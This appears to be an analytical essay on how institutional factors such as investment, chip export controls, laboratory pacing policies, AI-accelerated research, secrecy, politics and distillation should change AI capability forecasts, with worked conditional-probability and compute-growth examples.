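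If AI speeds up research inside these companies, as METR believes it has at Anthropic, national statistics will show it late, because only a few thousand people do that research. Outsiders would probably see it first in better models.

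## Which institutional facts should a capability forecast depend on?

Sociologists of technology have shown many times that money, secrecy and politics influence what engineers build, but they seldom say whether a particular fact should move a forecast by a week or by five years. A forecaster can therefore accept their findings and still not know which number to change. We can roughly estimate some of these effects from events in 2026. The factors a forecast might depend on are investment and energy, access to chips, laboratories' own policies, AI's contribution to AI research, secrecy, politics, and unwritten skills, or tacit knowledge.

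### Turning a fact into a condition

A forecaster who wants to include an institutional fact can start by listing the situations, s, that might hold. The list should cover every possibility, and no two situations on it should be able to hold at once. The forecaster then estimates how likely each situation is and how likely the event A would be in each:

P(A) = sum of P(s) × P(A given s)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a model passes a named test by the end of 2028. The forecaster puts it at 60 per cent if companies keep expanding their computing power at the present rate and 20 per cent if they slow down, and thinks a slowdown is 20 per cent likely. The overall chance is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 per cent. If bad financial news changes the forecaster's view of investors and raises the chance of a slowdown to 50 per cent, the forecast falls to 40 per cent, even though the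 forecaster's opinions about AI are the same.

The formula also shows which facts a forecaster can ignore. If A is almost equally likely in every situation, knowing the situation for certain barely changes the forecast. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions because an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't learn whether a particular decision would make it more or less likely.

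Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition and the event share a cause. For example, investors might stop buying chips because new models had disappointed them. The forecast capability would then be unlikely partly because research was already going badly. A government that imposed the same cut in chip purchases by law, while research was going well, should expect a smaller delay.

### A worked example with slower growth in compute

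Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of Epoch AI's range, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 27-fold a year. A capability that requires 729 times today's effective compute is two years away, because 27 × 27 = 729.

Suppose training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. Growth could slow this much without a crash. If a company starts from nothing and buys the same amount of computing power every year, its total grows 1.5-fold in the third year, from two units to three. If efficiency still improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year (1.5 × 6), and reaching the threshold takes three years instead of two (9 × 9 × 9 = 729).

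Research itself uses compute, and this is the most important factor missing from this calculation. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model of this dependence, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. On the logarithmic scale that such models use, 1.5-fold growth is 27 per cent as fast as 4.5-fold growth. If all progress slowed to 27 per cent of its present pace, the threshold would be about 7.4 years away. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the model rules out AI taking over the research and improving itself without more chips, an assumption the paper calls contestable.

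The answer also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves only twofold a year, close to what Patel and Han found in small models, effective compute now grows ninefold a year, and a threshold two years away requires an 81-fold increase. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year and the threshold would be four years away. The same change in chip purchases therefore adds one year, two years or more than five, depending on facts about how research works. A sociologist who correctly predicted the change in purchases would still need those facts to forecast when the capability will arrive.

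The example also assumes that the slowdown is permanent. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that progress could speed up later if a restriction on training compute suddenly ended and developers could catch up to where they would have been. Developers would then make up some of the lost time.

### Investment and energy

Investment affects how fast compute for training and experiments grows. Forecasters can track investment in company accounts, which list capital spending and *free cash flow*, the money a business generates after paying for buildings and equipment. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gives Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta has turned negative, so they must draw on savings or outside money to keep building at this rate.

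The $3 trillion includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to spending in any one year. Such contracts make a sudden stop less likely, but they commit companies to a level of spending, whereas the worked example depends on how fast compute grows.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) puts the four companies' spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. If compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year while spending grows 1.8-fold, better chips provide part of the remaining factor of 2.5. Companies can also use a larger share of their machines for a single training run, or run it for longer, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely. The comparison is rough because the four companies also build for other purposes, but it suggests that compute growth could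 slow even if spending kept rising at its present rate.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown for two reasons. Investors who were unsure of their returns would expand in steps, waiting to see how each product sold, and larger projects would take longer to finish. Revenue growth has weakened the first reason. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Some of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up. The second reason still holds, because higher revenue does not make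 a data centre much quicker to build.

Electricity affects the forecast mainly through delays, because chips without power cannot train anything. Forecasters can watch building permits, grid connections and power contracts. The spending totals do not show how many months of delay an electricity shortage would cause, so for now the risk of a shortage is a reason to widen the margin of error on compute growth rather than to lower the estimate.

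### Who can get the chips

Export controls mostly affect which companies have compute, not how much exists in the world. Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia chips by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

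The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The information comes from unnamed sources, and a company that hopes for milder rules has a reason to stress the damage. But the estimate is for a specific company under a specific condition, and outsiders will be able to check it against release dates.

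A forecaster might give Moonshot a 40 per cent chance of losing its access, and a 90 per cent chance of a major release within nine months if it keeps that access but only 20 per cent if it doesn't. The forecast is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 per cent. The forecaster should watch licence decisions, court cases and reports of smuggling, because these change the estimated chance of losing access.

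None of this changes when the world's best model reaches a threshold, as long as that model is American. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more over time, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. If so, chip controls should have a growing effect on the gap between the two countries, and a forecaster who assumed a fixed lag would overestimate the Chinese companies' capabilities.

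### Six weeks that cost three days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the internal numbers anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

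The AI Futures Project calculated how much this and other policies would delay dangerous AI. The first three rows below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The "intelligence explosion" is the period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

| Policy | Modelled delay (median or rough estimate) |
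|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Company waits 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| The wait is 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capabilities research gets at most 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

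The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use them. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model. Each generation starts helping with research later, and the lost time accumulates.

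If a forecaster thinks the chance that a capability has arrived rises steadily by 30 percentage points a year, a three-day delay lowers that chance on any given date by a quarter of a point, and a five-month delay lowers it by 12.5 points. No forecaster can estimate such a chance to within a quarter of a point, so a forecast of the frontier can leave out Anthropic's delay, though a forecast of Anthropic's next release should include it.

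Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may matter a great deal to a company's position but very little to when the first company reaches a threshold. If Anthropic would have reached a threshold in March and a rival in April, a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones the first arrival by only one month.

All four estimates come from one organisation that favours a slowdown, and mostly from one model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also notes that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the six-week figure leaves out. In a model where progress depends on research effort, that move could matter more than one late training run.

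The forecaster must also judge whether a company will keep to its policy. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and noted in September that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November, but within two weeks it announced a voluntary training delay, which Amodei was prepared to extend, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Karpf's argument is stronger for policies that require a company to give up a lot, and by the AI Futures Project's figures this one required little.

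Outsiders could observe laboratory policy much better if companies published how they use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports checked by an independent auditor. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research requires such audits, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored machines. The research share would be more useful to a forecaster than most public promises, because it is a direct input to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

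### How much faster AI makes AI research

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the largest institutional effect anyone measured in 2026. In the worked example, doubling the pace brings a threshold from two years away to one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, which would put the threshold 18 or 8 months away.

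To double the overall pace of progress, researchers must much more than double their output, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her argument holds for the numbers in the example. At twice the usual pace, effective compute grows 729-fold in one year. Training compute still grows only 4.5-fold, so efficiency has to improve 162-fold. That would take about 2.8 years at the old rate of sixfold a year, so researchers must find better methods about 2.8 times as fast.

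But they also need compute for experiments, and that has not grown faster. If labour and experiments contribute equally, a common simple assumption is

speed of research = √labour × √experimental compute

With the second factor unchanged, labour has to become about eight times (2.8 × 2.8) as productive. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits well but is weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

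The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this could not be the same one-time gain arriving later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough.

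METR's findings leave some room for this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That rules out Anthropic simply having trained larger models, but not that it began using its compute better. METR also thinks that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but it could not publish its reasons.

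For a threshold one or two years away, the explanations give similar forecasts, because under both, Anthropic is now moving about twice as fast as before. After that, progress should continue steadily at the new rate if nostalgebraist is right. If METR is right that AI's help caused the speedup, better models should raise the rate again, and a forecast that only doubled the old rate would soon underestimate progress. A second speedup at Anthropic, without a new training method, would favour METR's explanation.

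### What companies keep secret

Secrecy affects a forecaster's starting point, because outsiders measure released models while companies already have better ones. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.7-fold in the document accompanying one of its smaller models and rose to 1.9-fold when METR included recent internal models. Someone with access only to public models could still describe the record as a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

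A change in the delay between training and release distorts the slope of a capability trend, whereas a constant delay only means that the public sees each capability later by the same amount. Suppose a company holds models back for two months at the start of a year and for six months at the end. The public then sees eight months of progress in twelve, and the trend appears to slow by a third although research has not slowed. Forecasters will have to allow for this in 2027, since Lotz lists pauses in model launches among the steps Anthropic has taken.

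Companies' summaries can also hide how close a result is to a boundary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report put the central estimate of the acceleration just below two and added that it "seems plausible" that the company had exceeded two. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement that the factor was below two was defensible. But readers could not tell from that statement whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, which a forecaster would treat very differently.

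Independent evaluators with access to internal data are the best remedy so far. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted information that might speed up other developers. That is sensible, and outsiders who trust METR can still use its estimate of the acceleration with its stated uncertainty. But they cannot tell whether a new public result contradicts the hidden evidence, so they will not know when to revise the estimate until METR revises it.

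### Politics and public opposition

Political decisions affect a forecast through the other variables. A law can restrict chips, impose a waiting period or make a data centre harder to build, and a forecaster who included both the law and its effect on chips would count that effect twice. Forecasters do best to treat politics as changing P(s), the chance that each of these conditions will hold.

In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now also calls for a law, with rules that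 include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of self-improvement, though he still thinks that stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point because fast progress itself will start to frighten people. He adds that nobody has yet agreed on what "pacing" means in practice. That makes the size of the effect very hard to estimate. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a 60-day wait before companies may use a new model for research would delay progress by months, and a 15 per cent cap on research compute would delay it by about a year. The choice between these rules could depend on one committee's draft. A forecaster who gave the cap a 10 per cent chance of becoming law in time would add about five weeks to the expected date.

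Jedlička criticises AI scenarios for leaving out resistance, citing one model of self-improving AI that explicitly assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. The criticism is reasonable when someone presents a scenario as the likely one. It has less force against a conditional forecast, because the forecaster can state the assumption and let readers judge how likely it is.

Opposition also has to overcome the fear of falling behind. If legislators believe that any pause would give China the lead, they will vote against one regardless of the polls. Parrack's nine-to-one estimate also matters here because it suggests that the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind.

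### Could anyone uninvent AI?

In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The physics is in textbooks, but designers also rely on judgement they learn from older colleagues and from tests. If governments stopped designing weapons for long enough, the people with that judgement would retire and die, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the work.

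Their evidence includes countries that had help. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed about four years after the war to test a copy. Britain employed scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but took more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build one to its first test. The Americans had needed little more than three years, starting with much less knowledge. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to produce plutonium, which is slow however much the designers know.

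In an AI forecast, tacit knowledge affects how far other developers lag behind the leader. Training a large model takes a lot of unwritten skill, such as knowing how to rescue an unstable training run. If that skill were hard to pass on, followers would stay far behind, and a leading company that dissolved its research team might lose its abilities.

*Distillation* lets followers avoid some of this difficulty. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The follower gets examples of the stronger model's output without learning how the leader trained it, much as a builder of the TEA laser could copy the position of the capacitor without knowing why it mattered. An atomic bomb can't be used in this way to help design another.

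American officials think distillation has spread capability widely. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that three security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long the lag would be without distillation.

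Distillation can shorten a follower's lag, but a laboratory that depends on it cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to learn from. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues conclude that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese laboratories would have weaker models to distil. Chinese laboratories would also slow if American companies kept their best models for internal use, so a forecaster who expects more secrecy should also expect a longer lag.

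Uninventing AI would be harder than uninventing the bomb in one respect, because thousands of people have already downloaded capable models that would keep working even if everyone forgot how to train them. But the models need chips to run on, and chip factories depend on the kind of experience that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, so their argument, if it applies to AI at all, applies to making the hardware.

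### The case for leaving variables out

A forecaster who gave each of the seven variables just two possible values would have to estimate 128 combinations from only one history of AI. Most of the estimates would be guesses. The forecast might look more thorough than a trend line without being more accurate.

Trend lines also reflect the average effect of past institutions. The estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year is based on a period that included a pandemic, several changes in American export policy since 2022 and many arguments inside companies. A forecaster who extends that line and then lowers the result to account for export controls has partly counted those controls twice. The trend needs adjusting only if conditions change from those of the past.

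With few data points, an extra variable can easily fit noise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress in several ways. One version had a sudden jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, and it matched the points quite well. METR's version has a steeper slope instead of a jump. A forecaster who adds a term for "new model family" will fit the past better and estimate a smaller lasting acceleration, but cannot tell from the chart alone whether the term belongs.

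Leaving out a variable can make a forecast more accurate, even if the variable has a real effect. Suppose that omitting it makes the forecast three months too early, but the best estimate of its effect is typically wrong by five months. Including the variable then makes the forecast worse on average. Statisticians usually compare squared errors, which here are 9 without the variable and 25 with it.

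Institutional reasoning has both succeeded and failed. Gordon Moore based his 1975 forecast of a slowdown on a measured contribution to growth that was about to end. Some AI Digest respondents expected companies to hold back high scores on a computer-security test, but they were guessing at the companies' motives and guessed wrong.

### When to add a variable

A reasonable rule is to add an institutional variable only if it has changed since the period the trend covers, or probably will change, and its estimated effect on a named term in the forecast is larger than the likely error in that estimate. Other institutional variables should widen the margin of error. Anyone who adds a variable should also say in advance which observation would lead them to remove it.

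The ranking below is a judgement about the strength of the evidence in December 2026, so a low-ranked variable could still turn out to have a large effect.

| Rank | Variable | Term it changes | Evidence on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investment and energy | Growth of compute | Public accounts; a fall to 1.5-fold growth adds one to five years in the worked example |
| 2 | AI doing AI research | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Progress about twice as fast at one company |
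| 3 | Secrecy | Starting point and apparent slope | Acceleration of 1.9 instead of 1.7 with internal models |
| 4 | Access to chips | Compute of particular developers | Moonshot's release gap doubles if it loses access |
| 5 | Laboratory policy | Timing of models and share of compute for research | Modelled delays from 2 days to a year |
| 6 | Tacit knowledge and distillation | Lag behind the leader | Lag of 6 to 12 months, with distillation's share in dispute |
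| 7 | Politics and public opposition | Chances of the other conditions | No reliable estimate |

A capability forecast should depend first on investment, because companies publish the figures and converting them to compute is simple arithmetic, although the effect of compute on research remains uncertain. AI's help with research may well have a larger effect, but the evidence comes from one company and outsiders cannot see most of it. A forecast of the frontier should include both. A forecast of when Chinese or freely downloadable models will reach the same level should also include distillation and access to chips, which hardly affect when the frontier gets there.

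Secrecy ranks above laboratory policy because METR compared results with and without internal models, while the policy estimates come from simulations. Politics is last because the polls and letters show what people want but not what governments will do. If Congress passed a binding cap on research compute, forecasters would know its date and size, and it would move to the top of the list.
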